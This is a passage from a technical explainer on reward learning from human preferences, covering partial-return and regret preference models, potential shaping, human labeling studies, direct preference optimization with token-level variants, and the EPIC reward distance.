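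Acting greedily has the same weakness. If every step has a fitted reward of −1, an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to go right. The standard method, which treats the fitted numbers as rewards, can work under either preference model. That is a reason to use it when we don't know how people judge clips.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict which method would do better. They considered loops, meaning segments that start and end in the same state, and found the loop with the largest fitted partial return. If this return is positive, an agent that maximizes the fitted reward without discounting will repeat the loop forever. If it is negative for every loop, the agent will end the episode. Optimizing the fitted reward should therefore do worse than greedy action when this bias conflicts with the true task, and at least as well when it matches. (The table that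 summarizes this hypothesis appears to have the two methods reversed.)

They tested the hypothesis in the 90 small grids. The optimal policy ended the episode in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. In each grid, they tried every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, clips of one or two steps, and labelers that did or did not make mistakes, which made 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the hypothesis correctly predicted the better one in 73 of these. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

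Most runs were therefore unaffected, but the researchers could not explain what makes the best loop's return positive or negative. Someone who fits a reward to real preferences can't tell in advance which bias the reward will have, and may not know whether ending the episode is desirable.

The fitted reward can also speed up learning. In 100 grid worlds, the researchers fitted rewards to 100,000 error-free regret-based preferences and trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error. Agents learned faster from the fitted reward than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact optimal advantages. One reason is that the agents' Q-value estimates started at zero, which is already correct for every optimal action when the reward is the optimal advantage.

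The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the Q-learning settings using ten fitted rewards that were known to lead to optimal policies. The published version of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* reports that greedy action still did better than all the Q-learning agents. Greedy action also required no trial and error.

### Models between partial return and regret

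Simulated labelers can show how much a learner could infer if people followed a particular model, but not whether people follow it. The simulated labelers in these experiments also had precise estimates of the optimal advantages, which were available only because the grids were simple. A person watching a complicated robot may not know what optimal behavior looks like. Other models also assume that people care about what happens after a clip, but change what people must know or what the learner infers.

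Knox and colleagues considered an expected-return model, in which people judge a segment by its partial return plus the best return available from its final state. Unlike the regret model, it does not include the value of the starting state. The table compares these models when transitions are deterministic. The last column gives the probability, at γ = 1 and β = 1, that a person prefers the walk from cell 3 to cell 1 over the clip that goes from cell 2 into the wall.

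| Model | Score of an n-step segment | What shaping adds to the score | Chance of preferring the walk toward the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | G(σ) | γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) | 50% |
| Expected return | G(σ) + γⁿV\*(sₙ) | −Φ(s₀) | 88% |
| Regret | G(σ) + γⁿV\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀) | 0 | 95% |

Under the expected-return model, shaping can affect only comparisons between segments that start in different states, so those comparisons still reveal how the potential differs between starting states.

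*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the regret model to learn a policy without first learning a reward. It assumes that the best policy is a maximum-causal-entropy policy, which gives up some reward to be less predictable. For such a policy, the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to the action's advantage. The learner can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities, and fit the policy directly to people's choices.

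Suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.8 in every cell of the corridor, and the constant of proportionality and γ are both 1. The two actions in the walk toward the goal have a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two leftward actions in the other clip have a combined probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The model predicts that people choose the walk toward the goal 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time.

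This method treats the policy as identified, but not the reward behind it. Potential shaping and successor redistribution change the reward without changing the policy, so many rewards fit the same policy. But the learner can't add an arbitrary constant to the advantages, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

**SP3O.** In August 2026, Assmus and colleagues proposed a model that doesn't require people to know the optimal policy. In this model, a person judges a segment by the rewards along it plus the return they expect if the agent continues with the policy they are watching. The formula replaces the segment's last reward with the Q-value of its last action under that policy. Unlike the score in the corrected regret model, this score includes the effects of luck.

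The same person can therefore change their mind about the same two clips as the agent improves. If the agent acts optimally after each clip, the person prefers the walk toward the goal 88% of the time at γ = 1, as in the expected-return model. But if the agent always goes left and γ is 0.9, it gets −1 on every step after either clip, so both clips score −10 and the person is indifferent. The regret model would still predict that the person prefers the walk toward the goal 90% of the time.

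SP3O treats only the difference between two segments' scores as identified. It estimates this difference by collecting repeated choices for the same pair and converting the choice frequency into log-odds, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the noise. It then updates the policy from this difference without fitting a reward. Shaping changes each score by −Φ(s₀), but the agent's actions can't affect where a segment starts, so this change averages out of the update. Assmus and colleagues prove that segment comparisons give the same direction of improvement as the full task when the policy being updated is the one people are watching.

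The best clip length depends on how well people can predict what the agent will do next. In a longer clip, less of the score depends on this prediction, but people can judge fewer clips in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot and found that the best length increased with the total viewing time.

Another experiment compared SP3O with three other methods that don't fit a reward, on three simulated robots. The other methods used preferences between full runs. On every robot, at the longest run length, SP3O outperformed all three with at least one of its three clip lengths. The simulated labelers judged each pair 50 times and calculated the later return from what the agent actually did next, which a person could only guess. None of the other methods fitted a reward to segment preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether this model of preferences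 leads to better policies than the partial return or regret models do.

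## What people's segment preferences depend on

Unlimited segment comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition only if people compare segments by summed reward (the partial-return model). In experiments, human labelers also considered where a segment started and ended. A learner based on the partial-return model then wrongly counts what people expect to happen later as part of the reward.

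### A delivery game with known rewards

To test a preference model on people, researchers need to know which reward function those people have in mind, so Knox and colleagues taught people a reward function before asking them to compare clips. In their game, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 on a white road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1 every time the van enters its cell, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The episode ends with a reward of 50 at the destination, or −50 if the van hits a sheep.

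The instructions gave these rewards in dollars and told people to maximize the van's profit. People practiced driving on several maps, including the one used in the study. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Excluding the second group doesn't obviously favor either model, since hitting a sheep is very bad under both.

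When transitions are deterministic, two clips can differ in regret because they have different partial returns or different changes in state value, V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀). For example, a van that collects coins while driving away from its destination can have a high partial return but lose state value. Knox and colleagues formed nearly 30 million pairs of clips, sorted them by these two differences, and deliberately sampled many pairs for which the partial-return and regret models predict opposite choices. Of the 1,812 preferences, 1,437 came from this first round. A second round added pairs intended to help the partial-return model, including clips that continued after the episode had ended.

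### Which model predicted people's choices

Knox and colleagues first looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among pairs that differed by 1, and among pairs that differed by 2, people still tended to prefer the clip with the better change in state value, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

They then measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The loss in this table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual answer. The last column converts the loss back into a probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual answers.

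| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because no model can do better than a coin flip on a "same" answer, which counts as half a choice for each clip. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models.

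The model in the last row scores a clip as

G(σ) + aV\*(sₙ) − bV\*(s₀),

multiplied by a constant. In the partial-return model, a and b are both 0. In the regret model, both are 1. In the expected-return model, a is 1 and b is 0. The best fit to people's answers was a = 0.94 and b = 0.53. People therefore gave almost full weight to what could happen after a clip, but only about half as much to how good the starting position was. This is about halfway between the regret and expected-return models, and far from partial return.

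These values are averages over 50 people, so 0.53 could mean that everyone partly considered the starting position, or that about half fully considered it and the rest ignored it.

### Policies learned from the answers

Knox and colleagues also split the 1,812 human preferences into equal parts, fitted rewards to each part separately, and computed an optimal policy for each reward. With about 180 or more preferences per part, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 91, the regret model did so more often.

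The partial-return model needed the second round of data to do this well. When the researchers removed only the clips that continued past the end of an episode, its policy scored −12.7, far worse than a random policy's 0, because of the constant-shift problem. The regret model's policy scored 0.999, close to the optimal 1.

The learned rewards were also tested on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The regret model did as well as the partial-return model or better at every dataset size. With about 91 or 362 preferences, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the regret model.

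### How foresight becomes part of the learned reward

The consequences for identification depend on whether a and b are equal. If they are equal and there is no discounting, the partial-return model fits a person's answers perfectly, but the learned reward is the true reward shaped with the potential aV, where V is the return the person expects from each state. Much the same happened with simulated labelers who followed the regret model.

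Someone who ignored the future and judged segments by the shaped reward would give the same answers with the same probabilities. We can therefore infer a potential from comparisons, but not whether it comes from the reward or from the person's foresight. Even if a partial-return model fits the comparisons perfectly, people may not have judged segments by partial return.

This doesn't matter for an agent that acts optimally in the same environment, since shaping preserves optimal policies. That holds even if the person's expectations are wrong, provided that V is zero in terminal states. But the learned reward is a poor description of what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who compares chess positions and often prefers lines of play that capture the opponent's queen. The person only wants to win, and prefers these lines because capturing the queen usually helps.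 They also note that Christiano and colleagues' learned reward functions anticipated later rewards, which suggests those labelers were looking ahead too.

If a and b differ, the learned reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 and stop, or take two steps without reward and then collect 4 on a third step. Without discounting, it should take the 5. Now suppose a person compares all the one-step clips, including idle steps after the end, using the weights a = 0.94 and b = 0.53. With one-step clips, the learner can match any set of scores exactly:

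| Step | True reward | + 0.94 × end value | − 0.53 × start value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and stop | 5 | 0 | −2.65 | 2.35 |
| First waiting step | 0 | 3.76 | −2.65 | 1.11 |
| Second waiting step | 0 | 3.76 | −2.12 | 1.64 |
| Collect 4 | 4 | 0 | −2.12 | 1.88 |

The three steps of the longer route now add up to 4.63, so an agent trained on the learned reward will wait. This happens because the person counts the future reward of 4 in every clip that leads toward it but subtracts only part of it for starting in a good position. Each of the two waiting steps therefore earns a bonus.

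Starting both clips in the same state avoids this, because the start value cancels. The clips should be longer than one step, since one-step clips with a shared start can't show how rewards in different states compare.

Knox and colleagues' policy results don't rule out this kind of error. Their learners could represent the reward only as a weighted sum of features such as coins and roadblocks. Such a sum couldn't assign a separate potential to every cell, but a neural network that takes the van's position as input could.

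Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the person's expectations as two separate functions. In their model, a clip's score is its partial return plus the value the person expects from its final state. The scores of a step and of an empty clip showing only that step's final state include the same expected value, so comparing the two would reveal the step's reward. They prove that the resulting reward ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, even if the person's expectations are wrong. But the model assumes b = 0. If people fully subtract the start value, as in the regret model, every empty clip scores zero and the comparison reveals only the shaped reward. The fitted value of b is 0.53, about halfway between these cases.

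### Teaching people to follow a model

Researchers can try to influence people to express preferences that fit a given model, instead of looking for a model that fits people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This requires knowing the true reward, so it served only as a proof of concept.

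The second was to train people to calculate a score. One group learned to calculate a clip's partial return, called the "score so far", and another the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the best return available afterwards. Both groups practiced with feedback, and the researchers also told them how not to choose. Finally, the researchers asked them which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned. In a follow-up experiment, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then applied it in a space game with different rewards.

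The third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to judge by regret, the researchers asked which path reflected "better decision-making". They repeated this experiment in a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place.

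The table shows how often people's answers matched those of someone who followed the target model without mistakes.

| Intervention | People (with / without intervention) | Target model | Matches without intervention | Matches with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the number | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
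| Train | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then change games | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then change games | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

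The change-in-expected-return model is the version of regret that includes luck. Its question was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

In all four experiments without tunnels, regret predicted the answers of people who received no intervention better than partial return did. Except in the display experiment, both clips in a pair started in the same state, so the start state's value canceled out. Those experiments confirm that people look ahead, but they can't distinguish the regret model from the expected-return model. With tunnels, people's answers matched both versions of regret about equally well, so it is unclear whether they judged the decision or its outcome.

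Showing people the numbers and training them in the same game had clear effects for both models. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. With tunnels, neither question significantly moved people toward its target, but the question about where to start moved them toward the regret model.

The results of the smaller experiments warrant some caution. The statistical tests counted answers rather than people, and ten people gave about 500 answers, so a few people's habits could have had a large influence. The groups may also have differed in other ways. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the partial-return and untrained groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group.

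### Can training make summed-reward comparisons trustworthy?

Training can make people's preferences fit the partial-return model much more closely, and the effect can carry over to a new game. But a closer fit didn't always produce better rewards. Rewards learned from the preferences of the group trained on partial return led to poor policies, even when the learning assumed the partial-return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the training had not solved the identification problem Knox and colleagues described, because the data still lacked some of the pairs needed to rule out a constant shift. The policies improved when they added 50 program-labeled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early and the other did not end.

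Some foresight may also remain after training. If a trained person still gives a weight of 0.1 to both start and end values, the learned reward contains the potential 0.1V, and researchers can't detect this from the comparisons. They can check for it only when they know the true reward, as in the delivery game.

To add up a clip's rewards, trained labelers also need to know the reward for each step as a number, and someone who knows these numbers could simply report them. Training seems more useful if people can learn the general habit of ignoring what happens after a clip. The space game results are encouraging here, although the participants were taught that game's rewards too.

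People also seemed less convinced by the partial-return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the group trained on partial return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2, while the regret group rated theirs at 6.3. Ratings after the space game were similar, at 4.8 and 6.6. However, people who played it found the regret rule harder to apply and had more trouble concentrating, which may explain why that training had no effect on their answers.

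### What people expect from the agent

The regret model assumes that people imagine optimal behavior after a clip. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people instead imagine what they believe the agent can do. Their model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under this imagined policy. In a human study, they used priming to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which significantly changed those people's preferences. Neither the partial-return model nor the regret model allows for this effect.

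Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect one may go over the edge. A labeler who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the short road, and training on that preference could be catastrophic. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that labelers often did harm by assuming optimal behavior.

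When transitions are deterministic, the advantage under any fixed imagined policy is also a shaped version of the true reward, so shaping is harmless even when people's expectations are wrong. But this guarantee applies to agents that can find and carry out the optimal policy. A car that can't drive precisely, or that has learned from only a few comparisons, may do better with labels that take its limits into account.

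Beliefs can also change while people are labeling. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, acceptably or well in two episodes and then acceptably in a third. Their feedback on the third episode tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly before, and negative otherwise. They gave feedback on single actions rather than comparing clips. But if comparisons work the same way, labels collected while an agent improves will reflect several different potentials, and no single reward function will fit all the labels.

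A mistaken belief about the environment causes a different problem. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will re-enter on the right, and therefore approves of going left. A learner that assumes the person has correct beliefs and chooses based on regret will infer a large reward for going left, although the person cares only about the treasure.

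### From grid worlds to other tasks

The best evidence against the partial-return model comes from small grids where people could see the whole map and had just learned what everything was worth, which made it easy to look three steps ahead. The instruction to maximize the van's overall profit may also have encouraged people to think beyond the clip. Still, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) already cites these results from Knox and colleagues as a reason not to simulate human labels by comparing the summed rewards of short segments.

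Longer clips may reduce the difference between the models, as they did in the tests with simulated labelers. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of up to 200 steps from two simulated robots, because 50 steps were too few to judge the behavior. But nobody can accurately add up 200 rewards while watching a video. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) cites the peak-end rule from psychology, under which people give more weight to the most intense moments of an experience and to its end. Extra weight on an intense moment could change which policy is optimal under the learned reward, because that weight is not a potential.

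When researchers don't teach people the reward, it is also hard to tell which model people are following. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the robot's movements in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. They may have been thinking about what the robot would do next, or adding up their own reward, which penalized clumsiness.

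## Comparing full responses from language models

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two complete responses to the same prompt. Potential shaping can't change these preferences, because both responses start in the same state and end in a terminal state. These comparisons contain the same information about the reward as the policy that developers usually aim for in training. Neither source shows how much each word contributes to the reward, or how rewards for different prompts compare.

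### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. A state is a prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens written so far. An action is the next token, and adding it to the prefix gives the next state. A special token ends the response and leads to a terminal state.

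Rewards are usually undiscounted. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the last token receives the reward for the whole response and every other token receives zero.

Each action has only one possible outcome, so successor redistribution can't change the reward for any possible transition. The model also never returns to an earlier state, because each prefix contains everything written before it. The states therefore form a tree.

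Suppose a prompt asks for a snack, and the model can answer "fresh fruit", "fresh cream" or "salted nuts". Each word is one token, and the second word ends the response. The table shows the rewards before and after shaping with a potential of 2 at the prefix "fresh" and 0 elsewhere.

| Token | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| "fresh" | 0 | 2 |
| "fruit" after "fresh" | 3 | 1 |
| "cream" after "fresh" | 1 | −1 |
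| "salted" | 0 | 0 |
| "nuts" after "salted" | 2 | 2 |

The totals for the three responses are 3, 1 and 2 in both columns. At β = 1, a person prefers "fresh fruit" to "fresh cream" 88% of the time and to "salted nuts" 73% of the time, whichever column contains the true rewards.

When people compare full responses, it also matters less whether they look ahead, because the partial-return and regret models predict the same preferences. Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove this in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

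### How the reward is split among tokens

Comparisons of full responses to one prompt can detect every change to the reachable rewards except potential shaping, as with other full runs from a single starting state. They therefore leave one free number for each unfinished prefix, including the prompt itself. The snack example has five token rewards and three unfinished prefixes, so comparisons determine only two numbers, which give the differences between the three totals. A reward given entirely at the last token can lead to the same preferences as one spread over the whole response.

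*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes RED, a method that scores every prefix of a response and rewards each token for the change in score. This is the same as shaping an end-of-response reward with the prefix scores as the potential, so it preserves preferences between full responses even if the scores for unfinished prefixes are meaningless.

A constant shift is usually detectable here, because responses differ in length.

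### A separate constant for each prompt

The free number at the prompt shifts the total reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves all the usual comparison probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry comparisons determine rewards up to a single added constant if they link all the items into one connected group. For example, if people compare A with B and B with C, the two differences add up to the difference between A and C. But people don't compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own group and its own constant. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, there are 4,000 rewards, and comparisons can determine at most 3,000 independent differences.

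Another 999 comparisons between responses to different prompts could link all the groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which can make people's labels more accurate.

Real datasets also contain too few labels to determine every difference within a prompt. If people compare two responses only once, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are infinitely far apart, because the loser never wins in the data. In practice, a neural network scores all the responses, so a comparison for one prompt also affects the scores for others. *ResponseRank* points out that standard methods depend on this generalization to learn how strong preferences are. The generalization must also determine the prompt constants, since the comparisons don't.

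The constants don't matter when a model learns to answer prompts, because it doesn't choose which prompts it receives. They do matter when developers use reward scores to select training data from many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the 30% of responses they scored highest.

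Random selections would have had an average rating of 2.83, while the models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33. The researchers then changed each prompt's constant by subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to that prompt. This left every comparison within a prompt unchanged but lowered the selections' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.33. The drops were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences. Their original constants therefore contained useful information, even though the training comparisons didn't determine them.

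Ratings can provide this information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on differences in ratings within each prompt, with or without each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, including the averages improved the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model trained without them ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs correct instead of 75.3%.

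### Why the policy reveals the same information

Developers usually want a model to earn a high reward without departing too far from a reference model, often the same model before preference training. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses. (Papers on language models usually write β for this constant, but here β is the reliability of people's choices.) The best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability

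π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, r(x, y) is the response's total reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to choose "fresh" or "salted", and equally likely to follow "fresh" with "fruit" or "cream". The best policy then answers "fresh fruit" 53% of the time, "salted nuts" 39% and "fresh cream" 7%. Training has multiplied the probability of "fresh fruit" by 2.14 and that of "salted nuts" by 0.79. The logarithm of the ratio of these factors is 1, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

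If we know λ and the reference model, the policy determines total rewards up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons determine the same thing if we know β, so neither source gives more information about the rewards than the other. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always answer "fresh fruit", and comparisons would give more information.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, uses this correspondence to train a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward function. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

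r(x, y) = λ log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. The learner can therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of these probability ratios and fit the policy directly to people's choices.

The original derivation treated a whole response as a single action. It counted two reward functions as equivalent if they differed only by a constant for each prompt. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues extend this definition to tokens by also counting reward functions as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. They show that the best policy satisfies

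λ log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

for every token a and prefix s. Here, V\*(s) is the best achievable future reward after subtracting the penalty. The left side is therefore the original reward shaped with the potential V\*, which is the optimal advantage when the penalty counts.

The theorem shows that every reward function in the token-level Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that follow this model, along with the best policy for them. The theorem applies only when both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end.

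In the snack example, V\* is 2.24 at the prompt, 2.43 after "fresh" and 2 after "salted". DPO selects these token rewards from all the equivalent ones:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fresh fruit" | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 3 |
| "fresh cream" | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 | 1 |
| "salted nuts" | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 2 |

Every total is 2.24 lower than the original, so the preferences are the same. No other equivalent reward function has this form, because the next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after every prefix, and only one potential meets that requirement.

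The selected rewards depend on the reference model as well as what people want. If the reference model wrote "fruit" 90% of the time after "fresh", the DPO reward for "fruit" would be 0.09 instead of 0.57, but still 2 higher than the reward for "cream".

The sign of a DPO reward doesn't show whether a response is good, either. The average DPO reward over responses from the reference model is never positive. In the example it is −0.24, although the average original reward is 2. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses often fall during DPO training. Developers often prepare the reference model by training it on the preferred responses, so the average DPO reward for those responses has to fall below zero.

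### Which tokens receive the credit

Rafailov and colleagues also examined whether DPO identifies the tokens that make a response good or bad. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, they changed the offer to $250,000 and "entry level position" to "management position". The trained model's token rewards changed mainly at these two errors. The incorrect phrases "busted knee" and "iPhone" also stood out in the token rewards for summaries of two other posts.

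These are three hand-picked examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a different example in which DPO gave nearly uniform rewards to all tokens, although it gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens.

Which tokens are important can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) trained a model that learned a weight for each token. Only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still in the top fifth at the end.

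Even perfect credit assignment wouldn't show how people divide reward among tokens. DPO gives "$250,000" a low reward because no continuation after it can make the summary as good as it could have been. DPO would give it the same low reward if people's true reward function gave all the reward at the last token.

### Partial responses, reasoning steps and turns

When people compare unfinished responses, reward functions with the same best policy can again lead to different preferences. Suppose people see only the first tokens, "fresh" and "salted". Under the partial-return model with β = 1, they choose "fresh" 50% of the time with the original rewards, 88% with a potential of 2 at "fresh", and 61% with the DPO rewards. All three reward functions lead to the same preferences between full responses and the same best policy. As *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*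 (2025) notes, a Bradley–Terry model of full responses doesn't model preferences between partial ones.

The same problem arises when people compare two possible next steps in a solution. The earlier steps are the same, but each new step leads to a different prefix. Suppose only the final answer earns a reward. A person who judges partial return is then indifferent between two steps that don't reach a final answer, while a person who looks ahead prefers the more promising one. A learner that assumes the second person is judging partial return will wrongly assign the more promising step a higher reward.

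In a multi-turn conversation, a complete reply isn't a terminal state if the user can respond. The model doesn't control what the user writes, so the same reply can have several outcomes. Successor redistribution can therefore change preferences between conversations without changing the optimal policy. Comparing complete conversations with the same opening cancels the effect of shaping, but not that of redistribution.

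### Token-level preference models

Several recent methods try to give important tokens more influence than DPO does, usually without collecting new labels. This is difficult because two responses no longer share a prefix after they diverge. The values of intermediate prefixes cancel in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, but not if tokens have different weights.

In the snack example, suppose the first token has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.5. With the original rewards, "fresh fruit" scores 4.5 and "salted nuts" scores 3. With a potential of 2 at "fresh", "fresh fruit" scores 2.5 and "salted nuts" still scores 3. This reverses the preference, although both reward functions rank the unweighted responses the same way.

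Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted method depends on how the reward is split, and choose DPO's token rewards as a convention. They also ignore the prefix terms that don't cancel, but limit the effect by keeping the average weight in each response at 1. Their method improved on DPO by up to 9.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of how well models follow instructions. But in one setup, the score on a third test, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

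In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat each token as a separate decision and assume that its prefix comes from a fixed dataset, not from the model they are training. The comparison then contains prefix terms that are too hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms because they don't depend on the policy, and prove that dropping them doesn't change which of two policies makes a given preference more likely.

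But dropping the prefix terms can change the fit when people's choices are noisy. Suppose people choose one response 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2, and the prefix terms contribute 1. The policy should account for the remaining 1, but without them, the learner fits the policy to the full 2.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the hard-to-compute terms by using advantages under the reference model. This leaves a correction for how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the reference model's along each response. They also take prefixes from the dataset.

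*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) models a preference at every token position. If people prefer one full response to another, the method treats this as evidence that each token in the preferred response is preferable to the token at the same position in the other. Because these tokens follow different prefixes, the method also corrects for the difference between the prefixes.

One version of the method scores a token by its Q-value under the reference model, and another by its advantage. Only the Q-value version depends on how the reward is split among tokens. It predicts that people choose "fruit" after "fresh" over "nuts" after "salted" 73% of the time with the original rewards, but 27% of the time with a potential of 2 at "fresh". The advantage version predicts 73% in both cases.

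Nguyen and colleagues calculate the probability of preferring a longer prefix by multiplying the probabilities for its tokens. If one response has an 80% chance of winning at each of two positions, the formula gives that response a 64% chance of being preferred and the other a 4% chance. The remaining 32% is the chance that each response wins at one position, and the formula assigns it to neither response.

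Both versions still had higher average scores than DPO across six tests of general ability. With the Llama 3 8B model, the averages were 70.4 for the Q-value version, 70.5 for the advantage version and 66.2 for DPO. These tests measure the quality of the trained model, so they can't show whether people would make the token-level choices that either version assumes.

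## Measuring the error that unidentified reward causes

A reward function learned from preferences is rarely identical to the true one, so researchers need to judge how much the difference matters. They often train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true reward. But *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy can earn a high true return even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's least preferred option.

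Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two reward functions directly, using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which is zero if the functions differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale. When researchers fit a reward to partial-return comparisons, they train it to match potentials, but evaluating it with EPIC does not measure how well it matches them.

### How the EPIC distance removes shaping

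EPIC first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and A is a random action. The three added terms are the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s and the average reward overall.

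To see why shaping drops out, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term,
- γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second,
- Φ(s) − γm to the third,
- γm − γ²m to the last.

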